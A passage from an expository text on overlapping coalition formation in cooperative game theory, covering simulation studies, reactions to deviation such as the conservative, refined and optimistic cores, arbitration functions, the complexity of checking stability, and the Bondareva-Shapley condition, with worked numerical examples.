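Engineers have tested overlapping coalitions mainly in simulations. *An Overlapping Coalition Game Approach for Collaborative Block Mining and Edge Task* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) simulates people who use phones and laptops to mine a blockchain, a shared record of transactions. Miners pack transactions into a block and compete to solve a computational puzzle that makes the block valid. The winner earns a fixed reward plus the block's transaction fees. Because phones are slow, the miners buy computing power from a nearby provider. Those who form a coalition also pool their collected transactions, so they can choose those with the highest fees.

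Ye and colleagues compared limiting each miner to one coalition with letting each join up to three, averaging their results over 500 runs. When they varied the number of miners, the higher limit raised the combined earnings of the miners and the provider by 12.64% to 17.63%. When they varied prices, rewards or the number of transactions per block, they reported gains of about 14% to 33%, although in the text they describe some of these as gains for the provider alone.

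These percentages compare the structures that an algorithm reached, which may not be the best ones, so they aren't strictly gain ratios. They also don't show how much the miners gained. Ye and colleagues note that the computing power provider's profit dominates the combined earnings in most of their settings, so much of the increase may have gone to the provider.

The gain also comes from a different source than in the three-player example. A miner who joins a second coalition brings the same transactions to it without taking them away from the first, and pays no fee for joining. The simulation therefore shows what players gain from sharing something they can copy, but little about what they gain from splitting hours or money. The coalitions also compete for the same reward, so what one earns depends on how much computing power the others buy. An ordinary characteristic function can't describe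 this, because it gives each coalition a value that doesn't depend on the others.

Copying also explains the gain in *Federated Digital Twin Construction via Distributed Sensing* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2025). A digital twin is a computer model of something physical, such as a city's traffic, kept up to date with sensor data. In the paper's simulation, five servers each build one part of the twin using data from 20 sensors. Some parts need the same data, so letting a sensor report to several servers can help. In the disjoint baseline, each sensor could report to only one server at a time.

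On average over 1,000 runs, overlapping coalitions produced a better model than disjoint ones but used slightly more energy. Chen and colleagues show the difference in charts and give no percentages. The increase in energy use was small because sending data took little energy compared with building the model.

Chen and colleagues also varied the cost of changing which sensors report to which server, a kind of switching cost that the basic models omit. As this cost rose, the servers changed their sensors less often and the benefit from the data fell. Chen and colleagues add that disjoint groups may be necessary if each sensor's data has its own peculiarities, because sharing such a sensor could make the parts of the model inconsistent.

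Engineers had been using overlapping groups to share data for some time. *Cognitive radios* listen for frequencies whose licensed users are silent and transmit on them. They detect those users more reliably if they exchange measurements. According to *Distributed Cooperative Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2014), most earlier methods for exchanging data directly between radios put them into disjoint groups, although a radio could pass its measurements to several groups.

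In *Enhancing the efficiency of systems with overlapping coalition formation*, Valizadeh, Zhang and Mubin modelled suppliers of electric vehicle charging in electricity markets under three arrangements: no cooperation, disjoint coalitions and overlapping coalitions. Comparing the three separates the gain from cooperation from the further gain from overlap. In the mining simulation, the gain from cooperation was 10.42% to 12.48% when the number of miners varied, so overlap added at least as much as cooperation.

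Dang, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Overlapping Coalition Formation for Efficient Data Fusion in Multi-Sensor Networks*, assigned sensors to overlapping groups for surveillance of a wide area. They found that values in this setting are typically *subadditive*, meaning that two coalitions never gain by merging, and used this property to develop a fast greedy algorithm and another that prunes its search. The fast algorithm usually came much closer to the best overlapping structure than its theoretical guarantee required. This comparison measures how well the algorithm performs, but not how much the sensors gain from overlap. Chalkiadakis and colleagues also point out that the study doesn't address how to divide payoffs.

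### Overlap as a source of information

Overlap may also help people learn whether cooperating is worthwhile. Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues studied this in *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (2020), using a mathematical model and numerical calculations. Players in the model can contribute to a coalition, join without contributing, or stay outside. Part of the benefit goes only to members, and the rest goes to everyone, as with clean air.

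The players don't know how much their own contributions achieve. They compare their average payoff with another player's and tend to copy whoever is doing better. If all the players belong to a single coalition, they all receive the same benefit, but only the contributors give something up to produce it. Free riders therefore always look more successful, and players eventually stop contributing, even when every contributor gets back more than they put in.

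A small example shows how several coalitions can change this. Suppose three of six players contribute. Each contribution costs the contributor 1 and gives 1.5 to every member of the coalition, including the contributor. In a coalition of all six, everyone receives 4.5, so free riders keep 4.5 and contributors keep 3.5 after the cost. But a contributor who stopped would be worse off by 0.5, losing 1.5 and saving only 1.

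Now suppose each player forms a pair with each of the five others, and contributors contribute in every pair. A contributor gets 2 from each of two pairs with other contributors and 0.5 from each of three pairs with free riders, for an average of 1.1. A free rider gets 1.5 from each of three pairs with contributors and nothing from the two pairs with other free riders, for an average of 0.9. Contributors now look more successful, so others copy them.

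Vasconcelos and colleagues express the general condition in one formula. The share of contributors among the members grows if

R · (ε₁ + ε₂) − 1 − K > 0.

Here R is the extra benefit that a coalition produces for each unit contributed. ε₁ and ε₂ are the fractions of R that return to the contributor as a member of the coalition and as one of the public, and 1 is the unit contributed. K measures how much of the return the players fail to notice when they compare averages. With a single coalition, K equals the whole return, so only the −1 remains. In the six-player example, K is 1.5 for the single coalition and 0.3 for the pairs. K approaches zero in a very large population with many small overlapping coalitions.

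The main calculations used 100 players and a benefit that rose sharply once three quarters of a coalition's members contributed. With a single coalition, most players stayed outside. As Vasconcelos and colleagues tightened the limit on coalition size, more coalitions formed, and both membership and the share of contributors rose. Cooperation still collapsed occasionally before recovering.

In a supplement, Vasconcelos and colleagues kept every coalition at ten members and still found that more overlap made uninformed players behave more like informed ones. The tendency of small groups to cooperate better for other reasons, such as trust, therefore doesn't explain the result.

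One weakness of these calculations is that they compare overlapping coalitions with one coalition of all members, not with several disjoint ones. The six players in the example can be divided into three disjoint pairs in fifteen ways. In nine of these, contributors do better on average. In the other six, every contributor is paired with a free rider, and free riders do better. Averaged over all fifteen, contributors get 1.1 and free riders 0.9, the same as with overlap. Players in disjoint pairs could therefore learn the same thing if they changed partners often enough. With overlap, they see all the pairings at once, so what they learn doesn't depend on how they happen to be divided.

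The result also depends on players behaving the same way in all their coalitions, and on all coalitions producing benefits in the same way. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and say that the advantages need to be weighed against the inefficiency of running many coalitions. Their model can't be used to compare the two, because players look at their average payoff per coalition. Members pay a fee in each coalition, but with averaging, someone who pays ten fees appears no worse off than someone who pays one.

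## What happens when a player leaves some coalitions and stays in others

Players can keep the extra value from overlapping coalitions only if nobody has a reason to break up the arrangement. With disjoint coalitions, a deviating player gives up his whole income, so he only has to compare it with what he could earn elsewhere. A player with several memberships can quit one coalition, put less into another and keep a third unchanged. Whether he gains from this depends on how his partners react.

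Zick, Markakis and Elkind (2014), in *Arbitration and Stability in Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*, give the example of a vendor with 3 tons of sugar. He has agreed to sell 1 ton to one buyer for $500 and 2 tons to another for $900. Then a third buyer offers $700 for 1 ton. If he cancels the $500 sale and the $900 sale still goes ahead, he gets $1,600 instead of $1,400. But if the buyer of the 2 tons hears about the cancellation and pulls out too, the vendor gets only $700.

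### Three outcomes with the same totals

Chalkiadakis and colleagues compare possible reactions using the two construction companies that are building a campus and a hospital. Suppose company 1 has 4 crews and company 2 has 6. A large project needs 5 crews and pays 15, and a small one needs 4 crews and pays 10. There are as many projects of each kind as the companies want. Alone, company 1 can earn 10 from a small project and company 2 can earn 15 from a large one. Together they have exactly enough crews for two large projects, which pay 30 in total.

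The campus and the hospital are both large projects. Here are three ways to staff them and divide the money, with company 1's figure first in each pair.

| Outcome | Crews on campus | Crews on hospital | Pay from campus | Pay from hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 and 4 | 3 and 2 | 7 and 8 | 8 and 7 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 12 | 12 and 3 |
| C | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 7 and 8 | 8 and 7 |

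Each company gets 15 in total in all three outcomes, but the outcomes differ in how easily company 2 can profit from leaving one project.

### The conservative reaction

Under the *conservative* reaction, a group of players that changes its contribution to any coalition with outsiders loses its payoff from all such coalitions. The group then has no reason to leave resources in them, so its members withdraw everything and work only among themselves. The *conservative core* is the set of outcomes from which no group can make all its members better off in this way.

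Outcomes A, B and C are all in the conservative core. Company 2 would earn 15 alone, which is no more than it gets now, and company 1 would earn only 10. Together they can't earn more than 30. If the companies changed the hospital payments in outcome A to 9 and 6, company 2 would get only 14 in total and do better alone.

### The refined reaction

In outcome A, company 2 could also quit the campus and stay on the hospital. Its four campus crews could then complete a small project and earn 10. If company 1 kept paying it 7 for its hospital work, company 2 would get 17.

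Under the *refined* reaction, deviators keep their payoffs from any coalition they do not change. If any deviator changes his contribution to a coalition, all the deviators lose their payoffs from it. The *refined core* contains the outcomes from which no group can gain by deviating under this reaction, so it excludes A.

Outcomes B and C are in the refined core. Quitting one project would free three of company 2's crews or two of company 1's, too few for even a small project. Quitting both would leave the companies with 15 and 10 again.

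### The optimistic reaction

Under the refined reaction, a player can lose payoff for a change that harms nobody. Suppose company 1 puts all 4 of its crews on the campus, while company 2 puts 3 crews there and 3 on the hospital. The campus has 7 crews and needs only 5, and the hospital has too few to earn anything. Company 1 gets 3 of the 15 earned from the campus, and company 2 gets 12. Company 2 could move two crews from the campus to the hospital and complete both projects, but under the refined reaction it would lose its 12 from the campus.

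One could let deviators keep their pay as long as the coalition's value doesn't fall. The *optimistic* reaction goes further. The deviators can reduce a coalition's value, and even make it switch to a smaller task, as long as they bear the loss. From each coalition with outsiders they collect

max{what the coalition still earns − what the outsiders were getting from it, 0}.

The *optimistic core* contains the outcomes from which no group of players can profitably deviate under this reaction. In the case just described, company 2 would collect 15 − 3 = 12 from the campus and 15 from the hospital.

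Outcome B isn't in the optimistic core. Company 2 gets only 3 from the hospital, so it withdraws all three of its crews. It also withdraws one crew from the campus, where the remaining four crews can still complete a small project for 10. Company 1 still receives its 3 from the campus, which leaves 7 for company 2. The four withdrawn crews earn another 10 on a separate small project, giving company 2 a total of 17.

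The same move doesn't work in outcome C. Company 1 gets 7 from the campus there, so the move would leave only 3 for company 2, whose total would be 13. The most company 2 can get by either deviating or staying is as follows.

| Outcome | Conservative | Refined | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Company 1 can't get more than 15 under any of these reactions, so outcome C is stable under all three.

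Aubin's core for fuzzy games is even more generous. It assumes that a player who withdraws 40% of his resources still gets 60% of his old pay, whatever the others can do without him. Under that rule, company 2 could withdraw five of its six crews from outcome C, earn 15 from a large project, and still collect a sixth of its old 15, for a total of 17.5. But company 1's crews and the one remaining crew could complete only one large project, and company 1's own 15 would use up all the money, leaving nothing for company 2. Chalkiadakis and colleagues therefore consider Aubin's rule unsuitable for threshold tasks, where even a partial withdrawal can leave too little capacity for any task.

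### Partners who only care if they are hurt

Zick, Markakis and Elkind add a *sensitive* reaction, harsher than the refined one but milder than the conservative one. Players hurt by a deviation stop cooperating with the deviators everywhere, and the others carry on as before. A coalition therefore stops sharing its payoff with the deviators if any of its non-deviating members also belongs to a coalition that the deviators changed.

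With two players, the sensitive and conservative reactions are the same, because any change to a shared project affects the only partner. To see how they can differ, suppose three companies have two crews each. Any two companies can put one crew each into a joint project that pays 12, and a crew working alone earns 4. Each pair does one joint project, so the total is 36. Each project's 12 is split into 10 and 2, so that every company gets 10 from one project and 2 from the other, for a total of 12.

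This outcome is stable under the conservative reaction. A single company could earn only 8 alone, and two companies could earn 24 from two joint projects, no more than they already get. But under the sensitive reaction, a company can quit its bad project, earn 4 with the crew it frees, and keep the 10 from its good project, because its partner there had no part in the bad project and keeps paying. It then gets 14 instead of 12. If the companies shared each project equally, nobody would want to quit, because a share would be 6 and a crew alone earns only 4.

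The sensitive and refined reactions differ when a partner hurt by the departure also belongs to a coalition that the departing player leaves unchanged. In an example from Zick and colleagues, player 3 has one coalition with player 1, another with player 2, and a third with both. If player 3 quits the coalition with player 1, he loses his payoff from the three-player coalition under the sensitive reaction, because player 1 belongs to it, but keeps that payoff under the refined reaction.

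In one extension of the sensitive reaction, each player has a list of players he cares about and refuses to pay anyone who hurts them. A longer list makes the reaction harsher.

### Arbitration functions

*Arbitrators in Overlapping Coalition Formation Games* (Zick and Elkind, 2011) proposed a general framework for such reactions, which Zick, Markakis and Elkind later developed. An *arbitration function* specifies how much a deviating group S collects from each coalition c that it shares with outsiders. This amount, αc, can depend on the original structure and payments, who is deviating, and what they withdraw from every coalition. The four reactions correspond to the following rules.

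| Reaction | What the deviators collect from a shared coalition c |
| --- | --- |
| Conservative | Nothing |
| Sensitive | Their old pay from c, unless an outsider in c belongs to a coalition they changed |
| Refined | Their old pay from c if they withdrew nothing from it, otherwise nothing |
| Optimistic | Whatever c still earns beyond the outsiders' old pay |

The deviators' total is these amounts plus the most they can earn among themselves, using what they withdraw and what they already had in coalitions of their own. Let A\*(S) be the highest total that S can reach by choosing what to withdraw. Under the conservative reaction, A\*(S) equals v\*(S), the most that S can earn with any structure of its own.

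Zick, Markakis and Elkind require that deviators never receive money taken from what the outsiders were paid before, and that a group is never punished more for withdrawing less. αc can also be negative, in which case the deviators pay a fine.

An outcome is stable under a given arbitration function exactly when every group S receives at least A\*(S) in total. It is not obvious that this test is enough, because a deviation has to benefit every deviator and players can't move money freely between coalitions. In a three-player game, suppose any pair earns 6, all three together also earn 6, and a single player earns 1. All three work together and get 2 each. Forming a pair and leaving one player alone would raise their total to 7, but the lone player would get only 1, so the three can't all gain from this change.

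The two players in the pair can deviate without the third, however, and a similar smaller group always exists. To see why, suppose S could raise its total by deviating. Among the divisions of the new income that minimize the members' total losses, choose one with as many gainers as possible. If a gainer received money from a coalition that also contained a member who didn't gain, he could give that member a small part of it and still gain. That would reduce the losses or create another gainer, which contradicts the choice. So the gainers get all their money without the other members of S and can deviate by themselves. Since they withdraw less than all of S would have, their punishment under the arbitration function is no harsher. The proof assumes that the players have a best structure for any amount of capacity, which rules out the player with endlessly many short tasks.

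If S is the set of all players, the test also shows that every stable outcome has the highest possible total value. This holds under all four reactions because no outsiders remain to react.

A more generous reaction can only raise A\*(S), so it can make a stable outcome unstable, but not the reverse. The optimistic core therefore lies inside the refined core, which lies inside the sensitive core, which lies inside the conservative core.

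### Where the money comes from

Under the conservative reaction, stability depends only on each player's total income. An outcome is stable when every group S gets at least v\*(S), the usual core condition in a disjoint game where S has the value v\*(S). Zick, Markakis and Elkind conclude that players who expect this reaction gain little from a separate theory of overlapping coalitions. They think the theory is mainly useful for modelling how deviators and their remaining partners deal with each other.

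Under more generous reactions, stability also depends on how much each company gets from each coalition. Outcome A is unstable under the refined reaction because company 2 gets only 8 for four campus crews that could earn 10 elsewhere. The companies can fix this without moving any crews. If company 2 gets 10 of the campus money and 5 of the hospital money, and the other company gets the rest, each still gets 15 in total. Company 2 then gains nothing by quitting the campus, and this version of outcome A is stable even under the optimistic reaction.

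Zick, Markakis and Elkind illustrate the same effect with three players. Player 2 spends half of his time on a project with player 1 that pays 40. He spends a quarter of his time on each of two projects with player 3, which pay 20 each. He could earn 1 for each quarter of his time by working alone. Suppose he gets 2 from the project with player 1, nothing from one project with player 3, and 2 from the other. This division is stable under the sensitive reaction, because if he quit either project with player 3, he would lose his pay from both. Under the refined reaction, he would quit the unpaid project and earn 1 alone. To prevent this, player 3 has to pay him at least 1 for each project, though his total can stay at 4.

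They also give a division in which player 2 gets nothing from the project with player 1 and 4 from the projects with player 3, and they describe it as stable under the conservative reaction. This seems to be a mistake, because players 2 and 3 get 40 between them in that division, but without player 1 they could earn 40 from their two projects and another 2 with the other half of player 2's time.

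### Checking stability with small numbers

In threshold task games with very large numbers, checking whether any group would deviate from a proposed outcome is coNP-complete for disjoint structures and for the conservative, refined and optimistic cores.

With overlap, even a single player may face a knapsack problem. Suppose the ice cream shop also sells a 1,249-gram tub for $16, and a child with $16 buys it. This choice is stable only if no combination of the other tubs costing $16 or less holds more ice cream. It is not stable here, because the $7 and $9 tubs together hold 1,250 grams.

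When the numbers are small, the check is fast for disjoint structures and for the conservative core. Chalkiadakis and colleagues use two tables. One gives the most that each amount of capacity can earn, which is the knapsack table from before. The other gives the lowest total pay of any group with that capacity. If P(i, w) is the lowest total pay of a group with capacity w formed from the first i players, then

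P(i, w) = min{P(i − 1, w), pᵢ + P(i − 1, w − wᵢ)},

where wᵢ is player i's capacity and pᵢ is his total pay. The first option leaves player i out of the group and the second includes him. The outcome is stable if the lowest pay is never below the highest possible earnings. For outcomes A, B and C, the comparison is the same:

| Crews in the group | Lowest total pay | Most the group could earn |
| --- | --- | --- |
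| 4 | 15 | 10 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 |

Thirty players can form about a billion groups, but if nobody has more than 40 hours, there are at most 1,200 different totals to compare. The same method works for disjoint structures, except that the most a group can earn is the value of the best single task it can complete.

For the refined and optimistic cores, the check is strongly coNP-complete, so small numbers don't help.

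### Why generous reactions make the check harder

The proof for the refined core depends on choosing which players deviate and which projects they abandon. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have three days each and spend one day on each of three projects. Dora spends nine days on each project. Each project needs all twelve days and earns 5,184. The table shows what Ann, Ben and Cleo get, and Dora gets the rest.

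| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 144 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 144 |
| Cleo | 144 | 1 | 1 |

There is also a side job that pays 10. If it takes four days, Ann and Ben can free those days by both abandoning projects 1 and 2. They give up 4 in pay and earn 10. Dora would not join them, because she would lose far more than the side job pays.

If the side job takes five days, nobody can profit from it. Six of the shares in the table are worth only 1, but the players can't free five of the days that earn them without losing a share of 144. For example, if Cleo deviates with Ann and Ben and they abandon projects 1 and 2, she loses her 144 from project 1. She loses it even if only Ann and Ben withdraw their days, because under the refined reaction a changed project no longer pays any of the deviators.

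The deviators therefore need a set of players and a set of projects in which every player has a cheap share in every project. If a line connects a player to a project for each cheap share, the two sets form a *biclique*. A biclique with *a* players and *b* projects has *ab* lines and frees *ab* days. René Peeters proved in 2003 that deciding whether such a network has a biclique with at least *K* lines is NP-hard. Chalkiadakis and colleagues turn any such network into a game like this one, with a side job that takes *K* days. The outcome is unstable exactly when the network has such a biclique, and all the numbers in the game stay fairly small.

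The optimistic reaction doesn't help the deviators here, because a project that loses even part of a day can no longer earn 5,184, and anything else it could earn is far less than Dora's share. The check for the optimistic core is therefore just as hard.

Checking whether a deviation was possible would be much easier if each deviator lost only the pay from projects he had personally left, because one would only have to count the cheap shares. Under that rule, Ann, Ben and Cleo could pick any five of the six cheap days, give up 5 and earn 10.

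Players can split their capacity in the same way under all these reactions, yet checking the conservative core is still fast when the numbers are small. Much of the added difficulty in threshold task games therefore comes from the generous reactions rather than from overlap alone. If deviators must leave every shared coalition, the check needs only their total capacity and total pay, but if they can stay in some, it must also consider which ones they keep, and a group with m shared coalitions has 2ᵐ ways to choose.

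The check can still be hard under the conservative reaction. For the consultants with three-day projects, finding v\*(S) is NP-hard, so it is also hard to find what a group could earn by leaving everything.

### A complicated contract between two players

A reaction to a deviation can be hard to deal with even when there are only two players and we already know who wants to deviate. Zick and colleagues prove this with a contract in which the pay from one project depends on what happened to other projects.

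For example, suppose two players have six days each. Each spends two days on a large project that pays 60, which they share equally. Each also spends one day on each of four small projects, which pay 2 apiece, all of it to player 2. Player 1 could earn 1 a day by working alone, so he would like to quit the small projects. But under the contract, he gets his 30 from the large project only if the small projects he keeps cover four requirements: power, water, heating and drainage.

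| Small project | Requirements it covers |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Power and water |
| 2 | Heating and drainage |
| 3 | Water and heating |
| 4 | Power |

Player 1 does best by keeping projects 1 and 2 and quitting the other two, which gives him 30 + 2 = 32. He can't quit three because no single project covers everything.

With longer lists, he has to find the smallest number of projects that together cover all the requirements, which is the NP-hard set cover problem. The difficulty comes from the contract, since the best structure for two players is easy to find with the formula for leftover capacity as long as capacities are small.

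Zick and colleagues avoid such cases by considering only *local* reactions, in which the deviators' pay from a coalition depends only on what they did to that coalition. The conservative, refined and optimistic reactions are local, but the sensitive one isn't, because a partner hurt by the deviation also stops paying the deviators in coalitions they haven't changed.

With a local reaction, one can go through the shared coalitions one at a time. Let A(t, ℓ) be the most that the deviators can collect from the first ℓ coalitions if they withdraw t units from them in total. Then

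A(t, ℓ) = max{A(y, ℓ − 1) + αℓ(t − y)},

where y runs from 0 to t and αℓ(t − y) is what coalition ℓ pays if it loses t − y units. For several deviators, t and y are lists with one entry for each of them. Applied to company 2 in outcome B under the optimistic reaction, the method gives the following results.

| Crews withdrawn | Most it can collect from campus and hospital | Earnings of the withdrawn crews | Total |
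| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The fifth row is the deviation that makes outcome B unstable.

The running time is polynomial in the number of coalitions but exponential in the number of deviators, so the method suits small groups. It also takes the deviating group as given, whereas checking stability means ruling out a profitable deviation for every group. This is why checking the refined core can be hard even though the refined reaction is local. If players work in pairs and their contacts form a tree, the tree algorithm can be extended to check all groups quickly under any local reaction.

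### Which reaction fits which contract

In their 2009 summary, Chalkiadakis and colleagues suggest that the conservative reaction may suit people, who can see a deviation as a breach of trust. Software agents may have no reason to punish a deviation that doesn't affect their own coalition, so the refined reaction may describe them better. The type of agreement probably matters at least as much as whether the players are people or software. A company with separate contracts for separate jobs can often end one and still be paid under the others, even if all its partners are human.

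Some contracts make one agreement depend on another. A loan agreement, for example, may contain a cross-default clause, which lets the lender demand repayment if the borrower defaults on a loan from somebody else. Such a clause isn't local, so a borrower with many loans has to consider them all before missing a payment on one.

The optimistic reaction fits partners who care only about receiving their promised payoff. A client who has ordered a report may not mind if the consultant spends less time on it, as long as any loss comes out of the consultant's fee. The optimistic reaction fits badly if the partners care about the task itself. A city that has ordered a hospital probably won't accept a small clinic, even with a refund.

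Contracts can also be harsher than the conservative reaction. Zick, Markakis and Elkind mention mobile phone contracts, which usually charge customers for leaving early. Their framework can also include a payment or fine from an outside body. In outcome A, a fee of 2 for abandoning a project would be enough to keep company 2 on the campus, because its gain from leaving would fall from 2 to zero. An outsider who wanted to break up the partnership could pay company 2 to leave.

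Courts often make whoever breaks a contract compensate the other side for its loss. Under such a rule, company 2 in outcome A would owe company 1 the 7 it loses on the campus, and would be left with 17 − 7 = 10. If deviators always had to compensate the others in full, they could gain only by raising the total value produced by all the players. Every outcome with the highest total value would therefore be stable, however the players divided the money.

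All these reactions are fixed in advance, whether or not the remaining partners would want to carry them out. In outcome A they might want to. If company 2 quits the campus, company 1 can earn 10 by moving all its crews to a small project, more than the 8 it would get by staying on the hospital. The sugar buyer's threat is less convincing. She agreed to pay $900 for 2 tons, so they are presumably worth at least that much to her, and she would hurt herself by cancelling unless she could find another seller at a similar price.

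## Whether overlap creates or destroys stable agreements

How partners react to a deviation determines whether a particular outcome is stable, but some games have no stable outcome. Letting players split their capacity among coalitions can create a stable outcome where there was none or eliminate every stable outcome, because players have more possible agreements and also more ways to break them. Chalkiadakis and colleagues demonstrate both effects with three-player threshold task games.

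### Three equal players

In the earlier game, three players have 2 hours each, and a task takes 3 hours and pays 1. Disjoint coalitions can complete only one task, and any two players can complete it. If any player gets some of the pay, the other two can gain by leaving that player out, so the core is empty.

If player 2 gives an hour to each of the others, the players complete two tasks. They can then divide the pay at 1/3 per hour. Player 1 gets 2/3 from one task, player 3 gets 2/3 from the other, and player 2 gets 1/3 from each, so everyone gets 2/3 in total.

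This outcome is stable even under the optimistic reaction. If a single player withdraws any time from a task, the task can't be completed, and the player's 2 hours aren't enough for a new one. The three players can't all gain together, because their 6 hours allow only two tasks. A pair can either leave the third player completely or keep some of the work they share with that player.

| Pair | Earnings if it leaves completely | Most it can get while keeping shared work | Present pay |
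| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 | 4/3 |

Chalkiadakis and colleagues' proof considers only the pairs' earnings if they leave completely, but the conclusion is still correct.

### One large player and two small ones

Suppose player 1 has 9 hours and players 2 and 3 have 1 hour each. A large task takes 8 hours and pays 100, and a small one takes 2 hours and pays 1.

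If coalitions are disjoint, player 1 can complete the large task alone and earn 100, while players 2 and 3 do the small one and get ½ each. No group can improve on this. A coalition with player 1 can do only one task, so it earns at most the 100 that player 1 already gets. Players 2 and 3 can't earn more than 1 without player 1.

If players can split their time, player 1 can use the hour left over after the large task to do the small task with player 2. They could split the pay so that player 1 gets 1/3 and player 2 gets 2/3. Both would gain, and player 3 would get nothing. Player 3 could then offer one of them better terms.

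The game has no stable outcome under any of the reactions. The players have 11 hours, so the most they can earn is 101, from one task of each kind. Player 1 can earn 100 alone, and players 2 and 3 can earn 1 together. A stable outcome must therefore give player 1 exactly 100 and leave 1 for the other two. One of them would get at most 1/2, and player 1 could lure that player away by offering 2/3. This deviation works even under the conservative reaction.

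The best total is 101 with or without overlap, so splitting their time only gives these players new ways to deviate. After the large task, each player has one hour left, and any two of them can earn 1 with those hours, which recreates the earlier three-player game with an empty core.

### When a whole group is underpaid

As the previous section noted, an outcome is stable under the conservative reaction exactly when every group S receives at least v\*(S), the most it could earn by itself. Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, in *Overlapping Coalition Formation*, proved an early version of this result. In the game with 9, 1 and 1 hours, it requires

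p₁ + p₂ ≥ 101, p₁ + p₃ ≥ 101 and p₂ + p₃ ≥ 1,

where pᵢ is player i's total pay. Each player appears in two of these conditions, so adding them up shows that twice the total pay must be at least 203. The players would need 101.5, but they can earn only 101. An outside subsidy of ½ would be enough to make an agreement stable, with payoffs of 100.5, ½ and ½.

The harder part of the proof is showing that an underpaid group, or a smaller group within it, can share its gain so that all its members benefit. This is easy when coalitions are disjoint. If an underpaid group could earn more by dividing into separate coalitions, at least one of those coalitions would earn more than its members get now, and those members could leave by themselves and share the gain freely.

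With overlap, money may have to pass through several coalitions. Suppose player 2 could split their time between a coalition with player 1 that earns 8 and one with player 3 that earns 6. The three players currently get 5, 3 and 5, a total of 13, so the new total of 14 is enough for everyone to gain. But a first attempt at dividing it might leave player 3 worse off.

| Player | From coalition {1, 2} | From coalition {2, 3} | New total | Present pay |
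| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | – | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3 | – | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

Players 1 and 3 share no coalition. But player 1 can give 1.5 to player 2 in the coalition they share, and player 2 can give 1.75 to player 3 in the other. The totals become 5.5, 3.25 and 5.25, so everyone gains.

Sometimes the players who gain from a deviation can't compensate those who lose. Suppose players 1 and 2 would earn 10 in one coalition, player 3's coalition would earn 4, and the present payoffs are 4, 4 and 5. Player 3 would lose even if they got the whole 4, but players 1 and 2 could deviate without player 3 and share their 10. In general, the players who gain can deviate without any losers they can't compensate.

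The proof needs a division of the income that makes the members' losses as small as possible. Chalkiadakis and colleagues ensure that one exists with four conditions on v:

- Contributing more never lowers a coalition's value.
- Small changes in contributions cause only small changes in value.
- The total value has an upper limit.
- The players never need more than some fixed number of coalitions.

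The last condition holds, for example, if merging two coalitions with the same members never lowers their total value, because the players then need at most one coalition for each set of members.

Threshold tasks violate the second condition, since a coalition's value jumps when it reaches the threshold. Chalkiadakis and colleagues therefore give a separate proof that stable outcomes in these games have the highest total value. In the proof, every player contributes to every task in proportion to their capacity. In the game where three players have 2 hours each, each player would put one hour into each task. Everyone is then a member of every coalition, so the players can divide the total however they like.

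Letting players spread themselves over all the tasks also makes it easier to find out whether a stable outcome exists. An algorithm can choose the best set of tasks by solving the knapsack problem, involve every player in all of them, and use a linear program to look for payoffs that satisfy every group. There are too many groups to check one by one, but if capacities are small, the algorithm can quickly find any underpaid group with the tables used to check the conservative core. Players in disjoint coalitions can't spread themselves this way, and Chalkiadakis and colleagues report that several of them conjectured in 2008 that deciding whether a stable outcome exists is then hard even when capacities are small.

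### Time shares

In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley found an exact condition for an ordinary game to have a non-empty core. The condition uses an imaginary timetable in which players divide all their time among coalitions, so the time shares of the coalitions that include any given player add up to 1. Each coalition earns in proportion to the time it meets. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable would earn more than the players can actually earn together.

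To see why this condition is necessary, suppose an outcome is in the core, so the members of each coalition S together receive at least v(S). Then the sum of λ(S)v(S) over all coalitions is at most the sum of λ(S) times the total payoff of S's members. For each player, the weights λ(S) of the coalitions they belong to add up to 1, so the second sum equals the total payoff of all players. The proof that the condition is also sufficient uses the theory of linear programming.

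For three players, the only timetable to check is the one in which each pair meets half the time, which earns half the sum of the three pairs' values. When each group's value is its best total, the condition gives the right answer for both games, with and without overlap.

| Hours | Coalitions | Best totals for {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} | Half their sum | Best total for all three | Stable outcome |
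| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 2 | disjoint | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1 | no |
| 2, 2, 2 | overlapping | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2 | yes |
| 9, 1, 1 | disjoint | 100, 100, 1 | 100.5 | 101 | yes |
| 9, 1, 1 | overlapping | 101, 101, 1 | 101.5 | 101 | no |

In the game with equal players, overlap raises what all three can earn together but not what a pair can earn. In the other game, overlap raises what two of the pairs can earn but not what all three can earn together.

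Sometimes the players can follow the timetable. In the earlier game, any pair earns 1 per unit of time and each player has one unit of time. A single full-time pair is unstable, but the players earn 1.5 in total if every pair meets half the time. Each pair splits its ½ equally, so each player gets ¼ from each of two pairs, or ½ in total. Any two players then get 1 between them, which is all they could earn by working together full time. No other payoffs would be stable, because each pair must get at least 1 and the total is only 1.5.

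For overlapping games, Chalkiadakis and colleagues state a version of the condition that tests whether a particular structure can be part of a stable outcome. It uses v\*(S) for each group and adds a term for each coalition in the structure, because a coalition's earnings can go only to its members. These extra terms make no difference if the structure has the highest total value and no coalition has a negative value. In that case, a set of payoffs could be impossible to pay out only if some coalitions together earned more than all their members were due. But those members could earn that much by themselves, so the payoffs would already underpay them as a group.

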